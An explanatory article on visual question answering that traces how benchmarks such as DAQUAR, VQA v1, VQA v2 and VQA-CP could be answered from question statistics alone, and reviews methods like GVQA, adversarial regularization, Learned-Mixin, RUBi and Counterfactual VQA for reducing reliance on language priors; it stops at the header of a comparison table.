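# Visual question answering: telling reasoning apart from language priors

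## What is visual question answering, and what is a language prior?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question, asked in ordinary language, about an image. For example, given a photograph of a black cat and the question "What color is the cat?", a system should answer "black". Other questions require counting, spatial reasoning, or common sense. *Visual Question Answering*, Kafle and Kanan's (2016) review of the field's early years, includes a common-sense question about why a girl is crying. The most immediate use they see for the technology is helping blind people find out what a picture shows.

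Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the free-form version of the task, in which people can ask anything about an image. The task was attractive partly because answers are easy to mark. An image can have many correct captions, but a question usually has a short answer that a program can compare with the expected one. In their dataset, 89% of the answers about photographs were a single word.

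Short answers are also easy to guess. A system that replies "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" will usually be right, even if it ignores the image. So a high score does not by itself show that a system used the image, let alone reasoned about it.

A VQA system is a function f that takes an image v and a question q and returns an answer a. Most systems compare several candidate answers before choosing one, so we can also think of them as estimating P(a | q, v), the probability of each answer given both inputs. The language prior is P(a | q), the probability of each answer given the question alone.

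### Picking from a list, or writing text

From about 2015 to 2020, most VQA systems chose their answers from a fixed list. Agrawal and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent answers in their data, which covered 82.67% of all the answers, and trained a neural network to choose among them. One part of the network turned the image into a list of numbers, and another part did the same for the question. The network then multiplied the two lists element by element and used the result to compute a probability for each of the 1,000 answers. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes the general form of the output as a vector of K scores, one for each of K predefined answers. Such a system cannot give an answer outside its list, and training rewards it for learning which answers on the list are common.

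The same dataset also had a multiple-choice version with 18 options per question. The options included the right answer, guesses from people who had not seen the image, the ten most popular answers in the dataset, and random answers to other questions. The guesses were meant to make the questions harder for a system that relied on common sense alone.

A current vision-language model generates its answer as text and has no fixed list of answers. It joins an image encoder to a large language model, which *Large Language Models* (2026) calls the backbone. The backbone processes the encoded image together with the words of the prompt. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes the output as a probability distribution over the model's whole vocabulary, from which the model produces its answer. Evaluators either offer lettered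 options or ask for a free answer, which another language model judges.

The choice between those formats can change a score a lot. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compared them on the same benchmarks. On A-OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, the model Qwen2.5-VL dropped from about 87% with options to 30% without. But on V*Bench, which tests whether models can find small details, the older LLaVA-1.5 scored 8 points higher without options.

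Questions with lettered options are harder to score when a model's reply does not name a letter. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) reports that the scoring script for MMMU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, then picks an option at random, while the script for POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not there, uses a default answer. Other scripts mark the reply wrong.

### How ten human answers become a score

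For free answers, Agrawal and colleagues collected ten human answers to each question and gave a system credit according to how many people agreed with it:

accuracy = min(n / 3, 1)

Here n is the number of people who gave exactly the same answer, after a script lowercases all answers, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles. Three matches earn full credit.

Many descriptions of the score omit an averaging step. Each human answer has only nine others to be compared with, so to keep machine scores comparable, the researchers applied the formula to each of the ten possible groups of nine answers and averaged the results. If three people gave the same answer as the machine, seven of the groups contain all three matches and yield 1, while the other three groups contain only two and yield 2/3, so the average is 0.9. One match earns 0.3, two earn 0.6, and four or more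 earn full credit. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) still used this averaged form for TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in images.

Guessing can score well under this rule. Kafle and Kanan found that a system answering "yes" to every yes/no question in the photographic part of the dataset would score 71% on those questions, although "yes" was the majority answer to only 58% of them. The extra credit comes from questions on which a minority of annotators said "yes". On more than 13% of the yes/no questions, both "yes" and "no" had enough support for full marks. People agreed with one another only 83.3% of the time under the same rule, so a perfect score was out of reach.

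### The best guess from the question type

Making every answer equally common across a dataset would do little to prevent guessing, because a model can still use P(a | q), the probability of an answer given the question, even when P(a), the overall probability, is the same for every answer. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) points out that in the original data, the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those starting "Is the man standing". A model could guess well on both kinds of question even if "yes" and "no" were equally common overall.

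How far can guessing go? Suppose that a guesser knows only the type t of each question, which the opening words usually give away ("how many", "what color is"). For each type its best policy is always to give that type's most frequent answer. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = Σₜ P(t) · maxₐ P(a | t)

that is, the share of each question type times the frequency of the commonest answer within it, added up over all types. (The formula assumes one right answer per question. Under the ten-person rule, the average credit an answer earns takes the place of its frequency.)

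Suppose half the questions in a test are yes/no questions, and "yes" is right for 70% of them. The other half ask for a colour, and "white" is right for 40% of those. The guesser answers "yes" to every yes/no question and "white" to every colour question, and scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, or 55%, without looking at an image. A simpler guesser that answered "yes" to everything would score 35%.

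Using more of the question can only raise this figure. Suppose a fifth of the colour questions are about bananas, for which "yellow" is right 90% of the time and "white" is never right. "White" is then the right answer to half of the other colour questions. A guesser that answers "yellow" for bananas and "white" for everything else gets 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58% of the colour questions right instead of 40%, and 64% of the whole test. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments on real data, always answering "yes" scored 29.66% on the open-ended task, and giving the most popular answer for each question type scored 37.54%.

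Guessing this way works only when the test is in-distribution, meaning that its answers have the same frequencies as in the data the guesser learned from. On an out-of-distribution test, where the frequencies deliberately differ, the same guesses are wrong more often. If 70% of the yes/no questions have the answer "no", and "white" is right for 10% of the colour questions, the accuracy of the type-based guesser in the example falls from 55% to 20%.

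For a real system, the corresponding figure is the blind score, which is its accuracy when it receives the question and any answer options but no image. The vision-blind gap is its accuracy with the image minus its blind score. A system that scored 70% on the imaginary test with the image and 55% without it would have a gap of 15 points.

A model can still learn to exploit language priors in a benchmark with a low blind score. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that a blind test measures what a model can already answer without the image, not what it could learn to answer from patterns in the questions. The blind score also depends on how refusals are scored, since a model may decline to answer without the image. Brown and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. If a script replaced each refusal with a random choice, a quarter of those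 choices would be right on average on four-option questions, and the same model would get a higher blind score.

### Statistical and knowledge-based shortcuts

A shortcut is any pattern that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the question was meant to test. The term is also used outside VQA. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, and they regard many known failures of deep learning as examples of shortcut learning.

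Brown and colleagues sort the shortcuts in visual benchmarks by where they come from. A statistical shortcut comes from regularities in a dataset's own questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about filmed scenes, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2", and a model trained on similar questions can learn to answer "2". A knowledge-based shortcut uses facts that a language model learned in pretraining. For example, a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without the picture by using the typical height of refrigerators.

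This difference affects the remedy. A designer can weaken the "2" shortcut by including more scenes with other counts. The refrigerator question is harder to fix, because most refrigerators are of similar height and the model learned this before it was given the benchmark. Some questions allow both shortcuts. For example, "yellow" is the common answer about bananas in the data, and bananas are usually yellow.

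The meaning of "language prior" has changed along with the models. In papers on the classification systems, it mostly meant the answer frequencies of the training set. Long and colleagues use it for text patterns that a model memorised in pretraining. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) includes both the phrasing of the question and memorised world knowledge under "textual prior". P(a | q) covers all of these, as long as it is clear whether the probability is a frequency in a dataset or a model's own estimate.

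A language prior is not a defect in itself. If a photograph of a banana is too blurred to show its color, "yellow" is a sensible answer. The prior becomes a problem when the photograph plainly shows a green banana and the model still answers "yellow".

### Three meanings of "disentangling"

Many attempts to remove shortcuts start by distinguishing perception from reasoning. Perception extracts objects, attributes and relations from the image. Reasoning then combines them to answer the question. For "Are there more trees than animals?", a system has to find the trees and animals, which is perception, then count and compare them, which is reasoning. Researchers use "disentangling" the two to refer to a way of building systems, a way of measuring them, or a way that systems behave.

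Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, designed a system that separates reasoning from processing the image and the question. One network converts the image into a table that lists each object's shape, size, colour, material and position. Another converts the question into a program, a sequence of operations such as "filter red, filter cube, count". Ordinary Python code then runs the program on the table. That code receives no pixels and has no trainable parameters, so it cannot learn that "2" is a common answer. The two networks do learn from data, so they can still pick up regularities in the dataset.

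Disentangled measurement means crediting perception and reasoning separately for a result. In *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020) set aside the questions that fixed logical rules could answer from the output of a pretrained perception system, because these need no reasoning beyond the rules. They then scored models on the remaining, harder questions, where perception is imperfect. A model did not need separate perception and reasoning parts to be scored this way. MAC, one of the two they scored, carries out its reasoning steps directly on learned visual features.

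The dependence of an answer on the relevant content of the image is usually called grounding, and it can be tested by changing the image and seeing what happens to the answer. Goyal and colleagues did this by pairing similar images that call for different answers to the same question, so that a system that ignores the image must get at least one wrong. In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) remove objects instead. They run each question three times: with all detected objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. A question counts as well grounded if the answer stays the same in the second run and changes in the third, whether or not the answer is correct.

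A system can have any one of these without the others. On GQA, a dataset of multi-step questions about photographs, Reich and colleagues found that the logic-based model of Amizadeh and colleagues, which fully separates vision from inference, gave well-grounded answers to 30.2% of questions. For UpDn, an attention-based network with no such separation, the figure was 25.4% with ordinary training and 32.6% with extra training objectives that favoured the relevant image regions. UpDn's lead of about two points is small, especially as the labels of what is relevant are sometimes incomplete, and a symbolic system had the highest figure, 36.2%. But separation was clearly not necessary for better grounding, and even the best system with it was poorly grounded on most questions.

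Separate parts do not guarantee correct perception either. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car with a network that detects concepts and a logical rule that makes the car stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If training checks only the decision to stop, the network may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, so its accuracy is perfect. The error shows up when the rule changes. For instance, if a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is present, the car will drive on even with someone in the road, because the network doesn't detect a pedestrian. The same can happen in any system of this type whose concepts receive no direct supervision.

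## Why could early benchmarks be answered without the image?

### The first blind scores

DAQUAR, which Kafle and Kanan call the first major VQA dataset, has 12,468 questions about 1,449 photographs of indoor scenes. In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) trained a neural network on it to produce an answer from image features and the question, read word by word. They also trained a version without the image features. On the full test set of 5,673 questions, the network scored 19.43% with the image and 17.15% without it. Both scores are low, though even people who saw the images matched the expected answer only 50.20% of the time. The version without the image still reached about 88% of the accuracy of the version with it.

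On a reduced test set of 297 questions, the best score was 34.68% with the image and 32.32% without it. In one training variant, the model scored higher without the image (32.32%) than with it (29.27%), but the difference is about nine questions, too few to suggest that the images hurt performance.

People who guessed without the image scored more than nine points below the blind network. The paper's text gives their score as 7.86%, but its table gives 7.34% and lists 7.86% as the score of an earlier system, so the lower figure may be correct. The people had only common sense to go on, while the network was trained on thousands of answers from DAQUAR.

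The longer journal version, also called *Ask Your Neurons* (2016), tested some very simple guessing rules on the same data. Answering "2" to everything scored 4.97%, and giving the most common answer for each of five question types scored 11.35%. A look-up table that gave the most common training answer to each exact question, and left new questions blank, scored 15.44%, within two points of the blind network. Some of the blind network's guesses were sensible, such as "brown" for the colour of a cabinet. Others only reflected the training data. The network answered "6" to a question about the number of burner knobs because that exact question had appeared once in training, about a different image, with the answer "6".

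VQA v1, the dataset that Agrawal and colleagues released in 2015, is far larger, with about 614,000 questions on photographs, but the pattern was similar. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, report these scores for systems that learned from its training questions and answered its validation questions:

| System | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
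| Commonest answer for each question type | 35.13% | 71.31% | 31.93% | 8.86% |
| Question-only network | 48.23% | 79.05% | 33.70% | 28.81% |
| Same network with image features | 54.40% | 79.82% | 33.87% | 40.54% |

(Type-based guessing scored slightly higher in the original paper, which used a different test set.)

Access to the image raised the overall score by about six points, with almost all of the gain coming from the "other" questions. The image added less than one point on yes/no questions and 0.2 points on number questions.

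A small gap can mean that the questions are easy to guess or that the network extracts little from the image, and both were true here. The image features were a single list of numbers summarising the whole scene, which was enough to recognise a tennis match but not much use for counting. Agrawal and colleagues broke down a simpler network's scores by question type. Adding the image raised its accuracy on "what sport" questions from 38% to 81%, made no difference on "is there" questions (86% either way), and lowered its accuracy on "how many" questions from 44% to 40%. People went from 30% to 86% on "how many" questions when they saw the image, so the photographs did contain the information needed to count.

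The blind scores don't have this ambiguity, because they don't depend on image features. People who guessed without the image scored 40.81% on VQA v1, and the question-only network did better, as on DAQUAR. So some of the blind score must come from regularities in the dataset rather than from common sense.

### People wrote the questions while looking at the image

The workers who wrote the questions for VQA v1 could see the photograph. Their instructions described a smart robot that could recognise objects, scenes and expressions. The workers were asked to write questions that required the image and would stump this robot, but that any person could easily answer from the image.

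Workers were told to write questions that required the image, and a person would need it to be sure of the answer. But the answers could still be guessed, because people tend to ask about what they can see. Someone who asks "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" is usually looking at a clock tower. Goyal and colleagues call this visual priming bias. On questions that start with "Do you see a", a system that always answers "yes" scores 87% without reading the rest of the question.

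The bias can also favour "no". Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, studied yes/no questions about clipart scenes from the same project. For the 22 questions that began "Are there leaves on", always answering "no" scored 98%. Many scenes had leafy trees, but people only thought to ask about leaves when a tree had none.

Kafle and Kanan tested how much the 2016 VQA Challenge winner depended on this kind of bias. They used existing object labels to find photographs with and without people, then asked the system whether each contained a person. Half the correct answers were "yes" and half were "no". The system scored 47%, slightly below chance, although it scored 83% on the yes/no questions of VQA v1. Detecting a person is not a hard visual task, and Kafle and Kanan attributed the failure to bias in the training data rather than an inability to learn the task.

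### Some answers and some scenes are much commoner than others

Even without priming, a question narrows down the possible answers. Kafle and Kanan point out that an open-ended question often amounts to a multiple-choice one, since a question about colour, for example, has a colour as its answer. Some of the remaining options are also much more likely than others. In VQA v1, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions starting "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those starting "How many". The majority answer to "What color are the trees?" was "green" in 70 of the 73 times it was asked.

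Part of this skew comes from the world, since most trees are green. Part of it comes from the choice of photographs, since tennis does not make up two fifths of all sport outside the dataset. The photographs in VQA v1 come from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes that repeatedly shows some things in similar settings. Giraffes, in an example from Zhang and colleagues, usually stand in grass next to a tree. A system that has learned this pattern can describe the grass and the tree after recognising only the giraffe.

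Artificial images can have the same problem. The clipart library had no rain or open doors, so the answer to "Is it raining?" and "Is the door open?" was always "no". On the yes/no questions about these scenes, always answering "yes" scored 68.67%. A network without access to the scene scored 78.90%, and the best network with access scored 79.20%.

### The question is easier to learn from than the image

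These regularities would matter less if networks ignored them and learned to use the image anyway. The way they learn makes that unlikely. During training, a network adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss, typically −log P(a | q, v), where a is the right answer. If the network uses only the question, the lowest average loss it can reach on a given question is the entropy of that question's answers:

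H = −Σₐ P(a | q) log₂ P(a | q)

If the image always determines the answer, the most that the network can still gain by using it is H, the entropy of the answer given the question. H is 1 bit for a yes/no question with evenly split answers, but about a seventh of that, 0.14 bits, for a question whose answer is "yes" 98% of the time. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) makes the same point with the question "What color is the sky?". If the answer in the training data is always "blue", a network gains almost nothing by using the image.

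Early models may also have relied on the question because they could learn from it faster than from the image. A question is only a few words long, and the first two or three already predict a lot about the answer. The visual evidence has to come from thousands of image features, and which of them matter depends on the question. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) proposes that networks with two kinds of input come to rely mainly on whichever they learn from fastest, and supports this with experiments on several datasets. *Modality Competition* (2022) proves that when two encoders start from random values and train together, the network learns one input's features quickly and barely discovers the other's. The proof shows that a network can come to rely mainly on one input even when both are informative, but it does not apply directly to the VQA v1 network,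 which took its image features from a network already trained to classify photographs.

### Models often settled on an answer halfway through the question

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) examined how three trained networks used their inputs. One was the basic VQA v1 network. The other two, including the 2016 challenge winner, used attention, which gives more weight to the image regions that seem relevant to the question.

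Each network received the image and only the first part of the question, then more words until the question was complete. Halfway through the question, the basic network already gave its final answer on 40% of the questions, the attention network on 49%, and the challenge winner on 45%. For the question "Is there a tram to the west of where the people are?", the basic network answered "outside" after "Is" and "beach" after "Is there". After "Is there a" it switched to "yes", and none of the remaining words changed that.

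Another question was "How many different directions are the benches facing?" The network answered "2" after reading only "How many", and kept that answer as it read the rest of the question. The most common human answer was 3, but "2" still earned 90% credit, which under the ten-person rule means three people gave it.

The networks could often answer correctly before reading the whole question. With half the question, the basic network reached 68% of its final accuracy. On yes/no questions, the attention network was as accurate after the first few words as after the whole question.

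This experiment shows that the networks made little use of the later words, but not that they ignored the image, which they had throughout. To test their use of the image, the researchers took 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 different images and counted how often the answer stayed the same. For 56% of these questions, the basic network gave the same answer to at least half the images. The attention network did so for 42% and the challenge winner for 40%, so better visual processing did help. But repeating an answer was not linked to lower accuracy. On questions where the basic network gave the same answer to just over half the images, its average accuracy was 56%, compared with 54% overall. For the challenge winner, the figures were 73% and 60%.

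One reason is that people ask some questions only when they have a particular answer. In VQA v1, people asked "What covers the ground?" only about photographs of snow, so a network could learn to answer "snow" without using the image. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh accept that this behaviour was in a sense correct, since the networks were trained to capture the statistics of the dataset.

### VQA v2 adds a second image with a different answer

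One remedy for a dataset that rewards guessing is to change the dataset. Zhang and colleagues did this first for the clipart scenes. They asked workers to edit each scene as little as possible so that the answer to its question flipped, for example by moving the sun out from behind a cloud. They scored networks on pairs of scenes, giving credit only if both answers were right. A network that sees only the question scores zero because it must give the same answer for both scenes. Their best network got 9.84% of the pairs right after training on the original scenes and 34.73% after training on the balanced ones.

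Workers could not easily edit photographs, so Goyal and colleagues had them choose different ones instead. For each image and question in VQA v1, a worker saw the 24 most similar images in the collection, as measured by the features of an image-classification network. The worker had to pick one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. For example, "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if the new image has a woman in it. Ten other workers then answered the question for the chosen image, and their most common answer became the new answer. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as VQA v1.

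The procedure didn't always work. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable image among the 24. Sometimes the object the question asked about was so small that the similar images lacked it. In other cases the answer needed was too rare, as when a worker had to find a banana that wasn't yellow. So some of the easiest questions to guess never got a second image. For about 9% of the questions, the majority answer among the ten new ones was the same as before.

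Still, the answers became much more varied. Goyal and colleagues calculated the entropy of the answers within each question type, and the average, which gave more weight to more common types, rose by 56%. "Yes" and "no" became more evenly balanced, and "baseball" became slightly more common than "tennis" among the sports answers.

They then tested existing networks on the new data:

| Network | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained and tested on v2 |
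|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 43.01% |
| Same network with image features | 54.40% | 47.56% | 51.62% |
| Co-attention network | 57.09% | 50.31% | 54.57% |
| 2016 challenge winner | 60.36% | 54.22% | 59.14% |

All the networks trained on v1 lost between six and seven points when tested on v2 instead. The question-only network lost as much as the others. It never sees the images, so its loss can't be explained by v2's similar-looking image pairs being harder to interpret. The losses were also largest where guessing had worked best. On yes/no questions, the challenge winner fell from 81.20% to 70.40%, while on number questions and the "other" group it lost only about three points.

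Training on v2 recovered part of the loss. Some of this came from having twice as much data, but the networks that used images also scored higher with a v2 training set of the original size. More importantly, the vision-blind gap of the basic network grew from 6.2 to 8.6 points. The pairs show more directly that the co-attention network got better at telling similar images apart. After training on v1, it gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in 13.5%. After training on v2, it still gave the same answer in 49.4% of pairs and got both right in 17.7%.

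### What balancing left in place

The question-only network still scored 43.01% after training on v2, about five points less than on v1. Version 2 pairs most questions with a second image meant to change the answer, but a system that can't see the images can still get one of each pair right. It could also get every unpaired question right. About 78 of every 100 original questions received a second image, which makes 178 test items. If about nine of those 78 kept their old answer, a perfect guesser could get roughly 109 of the 178 right, or about 60%, not counting partial credit.

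The improvement was also uneven. Between v1 and v2, the score of the question-only network in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* fell from 79.05% to 67.95% on yes/no questions, but only from 28.81% to 27.20% on "other" questions, which include those about colours and sports.

*Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) shows how much of the remaining blind score came from shortcuts. It separates easy v2 validation questions, which simple rules answer correctly, from counterexamples, which the rules get wrong. A question-only network scored 60.88% on the easy questions, 13.98% on the counterexamples and 44.12% overall. Some of the rules combine words in the question with objects in the image. For instance, a rule might answer "tennis" whenever the question mentions a sport and the image contains a racket, even if the racket is in a shop window. A model that follows such a rule uses the image,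 so a blind score would not reveal its reliance on the shortcut.

VQA v2 also remained an in-distribution test, so models could still improve their scores by learning whatever skew was left in the training data. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) found that the wrong answers of two leading models of the time on v2 still leaned heavily towards certain common answers. Penalising this bias requires an out-of-distribution test. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues built one, VQA-CP, by rearranging the same questions.

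## Can a model be trained not to rely on the usual answer?

### VQA-CP makes the usual answers rare

To build VQA-CP ("CP" stands for "changing priors"), Agrawal and colleagues pooled the training and validation questions of an existing dataset and grouped them by question type and answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but if the dog is black, its question belongs to another group. They then put each whole group into either the new training set or the new test set. If the group with the answer "white" is in the training set, "white" is never the expected answer to a test question of that type.

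A program assigned the groups one at a time and chose training groups that covered as many of the words in the test groups as possible, so that the test would not ask about things absent from training. In VQA-CP v2, the version made from VQA v2, 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in the training questions. The training and test images come from the same collection, but how often each answer is right differs between the two sets. For questions starting "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in the training set and "baseball" in the test set.

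Agrawal and colleagues trained existing systems on each dataset and tested them on questions from the same dataset:

| System | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CP v2, yes/no only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for each question type | 32.06% | 8.76% | 19.36% |
| Question-only network | 43.01% | 15.95% | 35.09% |
| Same network with image features | 51.61% | 19.73% | 34.25% |
| SAN | 52.02% | 24.96% | 38.35% |
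| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% | 41.01% |

SAN (stacked attention network) uses the question to weight the image regions in two rounds. MCB won the 2016 challenge. A module network, the type of system the next section covers, fell from 51.62% to 27.47%. The type-based guesser would score zero on VQA-CP if the ten annotators always agreed.

SAN lost exactly as many points as the network that never saw an image. On yes/no questions, the networks scored below the roughly 50% that random guessing would earn, because they had learned to prefer answers that were now usually wrong.

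But a large drop in accuracy does not prove that a network made no use of the image. MCB still scored 20 points higher than the question-only network. A network that combines evidence from the image with how common each answer is will also lose accuracy when the usual answers change, and combining them is the right approach on an in-distribution test.

### GVQA separates what to look for from what kind of answer to give

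Agrawal and colleagues also designed a network, GVQA (Grounded VQA), to make the usual answers harder to learn. They reasoned that a question specifies both what to look for in the image and what kind of answer to give, so GVQA handles the two in separate parts.

One part of GVQA takes a question such as "What color is the dog?", drops the opening words that mark the question type, and uses the rest to find the dog. From a set of about 2,000 concepts, it then outputs those it recognises there, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". This part can't learn that "What color is the" usually goes with "white", because it never receives those words. Another part reads the whole question and predicts which of 50 clusters of answers is relevant, in this case colours. A final part combines the two outputs and answers "black".

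The model handles yes/no questions differently. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", it uses a grammatical rule to extract the word "shorts", and a small network checks whether shorts are among the concepts recognised in the image.

GVQA, which uses SAN's attention mechanism, scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for SAN. Almost all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.35% to 57.99%. On "other" questions, it rose only from 21.74% to 22.14%.

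Agrawal and colleagues then replaced parts of GVQA with ordinary ones and tested the results on VQA-CP v1. When they replaced the rule that extracts the concept with a learned question encoder, yes/no accuracy fell from 64.72% to 35.96%, about the same as SAN's. Giving the visual part the whole question lowered overall accuracy from 39.23% to 33.55%. Replacing the part that predicts the kind of answer made almost no difference (39.40%), but that part makes GVQA easier to inspect because it shows whether a wrong answer came from predicting the wrong kind of answer or from misreading the image. On VQA v2, where the usual answers still help, GVQA scored 48.24% and SAN 52.02%.

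### Training against a question-only opponent

GVQA needs a special architecture. Most later researchers kept existing networks and changed the training, usually by adding a small auxiliary network that takes only the question as input.

In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, the helper is an opponent. The main network encodes the question as a list of numbers, and the opponent tries to predict the answer from that list alone. The main network has to answer correctly while making the opponent fail:

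min over f, g, h and max over f_Q of  L_VQA(f, g, h) − λ · L_QA(f_Q, g)

Here g encodes the question, h encodes the image, f combines the two encodings into an answer, and f_Q is the opponent. L_VQA is the main network's loss and L_QA is the opponent's. Training adjusts f_Q to reduce L_QA, but flips the sign of the opponent's gradient before applying it to g, which pushes g to increase L_QA.

If the weight λ is too large, the encoding loses even the information that a "What color" question needs a colour as its answer. A further term therefore rewards the network for being more certain with the image than the opponent is without it. "Blue" can then remain a reasonable first guess about the sky, as long as the image makes the network more certain of that answer or changes it.

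With both terms, the overall accuracy of the attention network UpDn on VQA-CP v2 rose from 39.74% to 41.17%. Its accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.27% to 65.49%, but its accuracy on "other" questions fell from 46.05% to 35.48%.

Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, tried the opponent on another implementation of UpDn, without the additional term. They held out a tenth of the training questions to measure accuracy when the answer frequencies had not changed. The opponent at first lowered the test score from 38.80% to 36.33%. Introducing it gradually raised the test score to 42.33%, but accuracy on the held-out questions was 56.90%, compared with 67.76% for the ordinary network. The regularised networks also tended to ignore important words in the question and pick out whatever was most conspicuous in the image. This is a plausible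 side effect, since an encoding that contains less information about the answer may also preserve less of the question.

### Letting a helper take the easy questions

A question-only network can also help by answering the easily guessed questions itself, so that the main network has less reason to learn the usual answers. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a helper that sees only the question type and gives each answer a probability b. They then train the main network, whose own probability for each answer is p, on the combined prediction

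p̂ ∝ p × b

In a method called the bias product, the training loss applies to p̂, the combined prediction of the main network and a helper, but training changes only the main network. At test time the method drops the helper and uses only p, the main network's own prediction.

Suppose the training data contain ten pictures of bananas, nine yellow and one green, and the only possible answers are "yellow" and "green". The main network is still untrained and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The helper gives "yellow" 0.9 and "green" 0.1. Combining the two predictions gives 0.9 for "yellow" and 0.1 for "green".

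For this loss, the gradient on the network's score for the right answer has size 1 − p̂(right answer). It measures how strongly each picture pushes the network towards its answer:

| | Without the helper | With the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Push from each yellow banana | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Push from the green banana | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Net push towards "yellow" from all ten | 9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 4 | 9 × 0.1 − 0.9 = 0 |

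Without the helper, the network can reduce its loss just by answering "yellow" more often, but with the helper this no longer works. The pictures still push in different directions, so the network can reduce its loss further only by responding to something that differs between them, such as the colour of the banana. However, the ten pictures now push with a combined strength of 1.8 instead of 5. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their method effectively reduces the amount of training data.

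The bias product barely helped on VQA-CP v2, raising UpDn's score from 39.18% to 39.93%. The method assumes that, once the answer is known, the helper's input is independent of everything else in the example. If the main network can detect when the helper is likely to be wrong, it can learn to cancel out the helper's mistakes, and it keeps doing so after the helper is removed. Clark and colleagues showed this in an artificial task with three possible labels, where a marker usually indicated the correct one. On examples where the marker was random, the trained network avoided the indicated label, giving it an average probability of 22.5% when a neutral network would have given it 33%.

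Their improved method, Learned-Mixin, lets the network decide how far to trust the helper on each example x:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

Learned-Mixin is the same as the bias product when g(x) is 1, and the helper has no influence when g(x) is 0. For "Is this a black bear?", where the usual answer "no" was right, g(x) was 4.65. For "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" makes no sense, g(x) was 0. Learned-Mixin scored 48.69%.

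The network can bypass this by setting g(x) close to 0 everywhere and learning the usual answers itself. A version called Learned-Mixin +H discourages this with a penalty that grows as the helper's contribution becomes more even across the answers. It scored 52.05%, but Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using test scores, which they call an important caveat.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, train the helper and the main network together. The helper turns the question into a mask, with one value between 0 and 1 for each answer, and the mask multiplies the main network's scores:

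masked scores = f(v, q) ⊙ σ(m(q))

where f(v, q) is the main network's list of scores, m(q) is the helper's output, σ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplying answer by answer. In their example, the mask lowers the loss on a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and raises the loss on a green one from 0.69 to 1.20. The network therefore learns less from the yellow banana and more from the green one, as with the bias product.

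RUBi raised the score of Cadene and colleagues' own baseline network on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11%. They also trained networks on VQA v1 and compared the image regions that received most attention with the regions that people considered relevant. With RUBi, the rank correlation rose from 0.431 to 0.443 for the baseline and fell from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDn. There is therefore little sign that RUBi changed which regions received most attention.

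### Subtracting the effect of the question

In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) argue that discarding the question-only helper after training loses useful information. The question "What color is the banana?" suggests "yellow", which may be wrong, but it also indicates that the answer is a colour. Their method, CF-VQA, keeps the helper at test time and subtracts its effect.

CF-VQA has three parts, which score each answer from the question alone (z_q), from the image alone (z_v), and from both together (z_k). A function h fuses the three scores. In one version it adds them, giving h = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k). The score used at test time is

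TIE = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, c, c)

The first term is the ordinary fused score. The second replaces the two scores that depend on the image with a learned constant c, which is the same for every answer. This term estimates what the score would have been if the system had been given the question but not the image. In causal inference, the effect of the question by itself is called the natural direct effect. Subtracting it from the total effect leaves the total indirect effect, or TIE.

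On Cadene and colleagues' baseline network, the additive version scored 48.27% with the helper discarded in the usual way and 55.05% with the subtraction. Niu and colleagues compared it with earlier methods on VQA-CP v2. (Their figures for Learned-Mixin differ from Clark and colleagues' by less than 0.1 points.)

| Training method | Network | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
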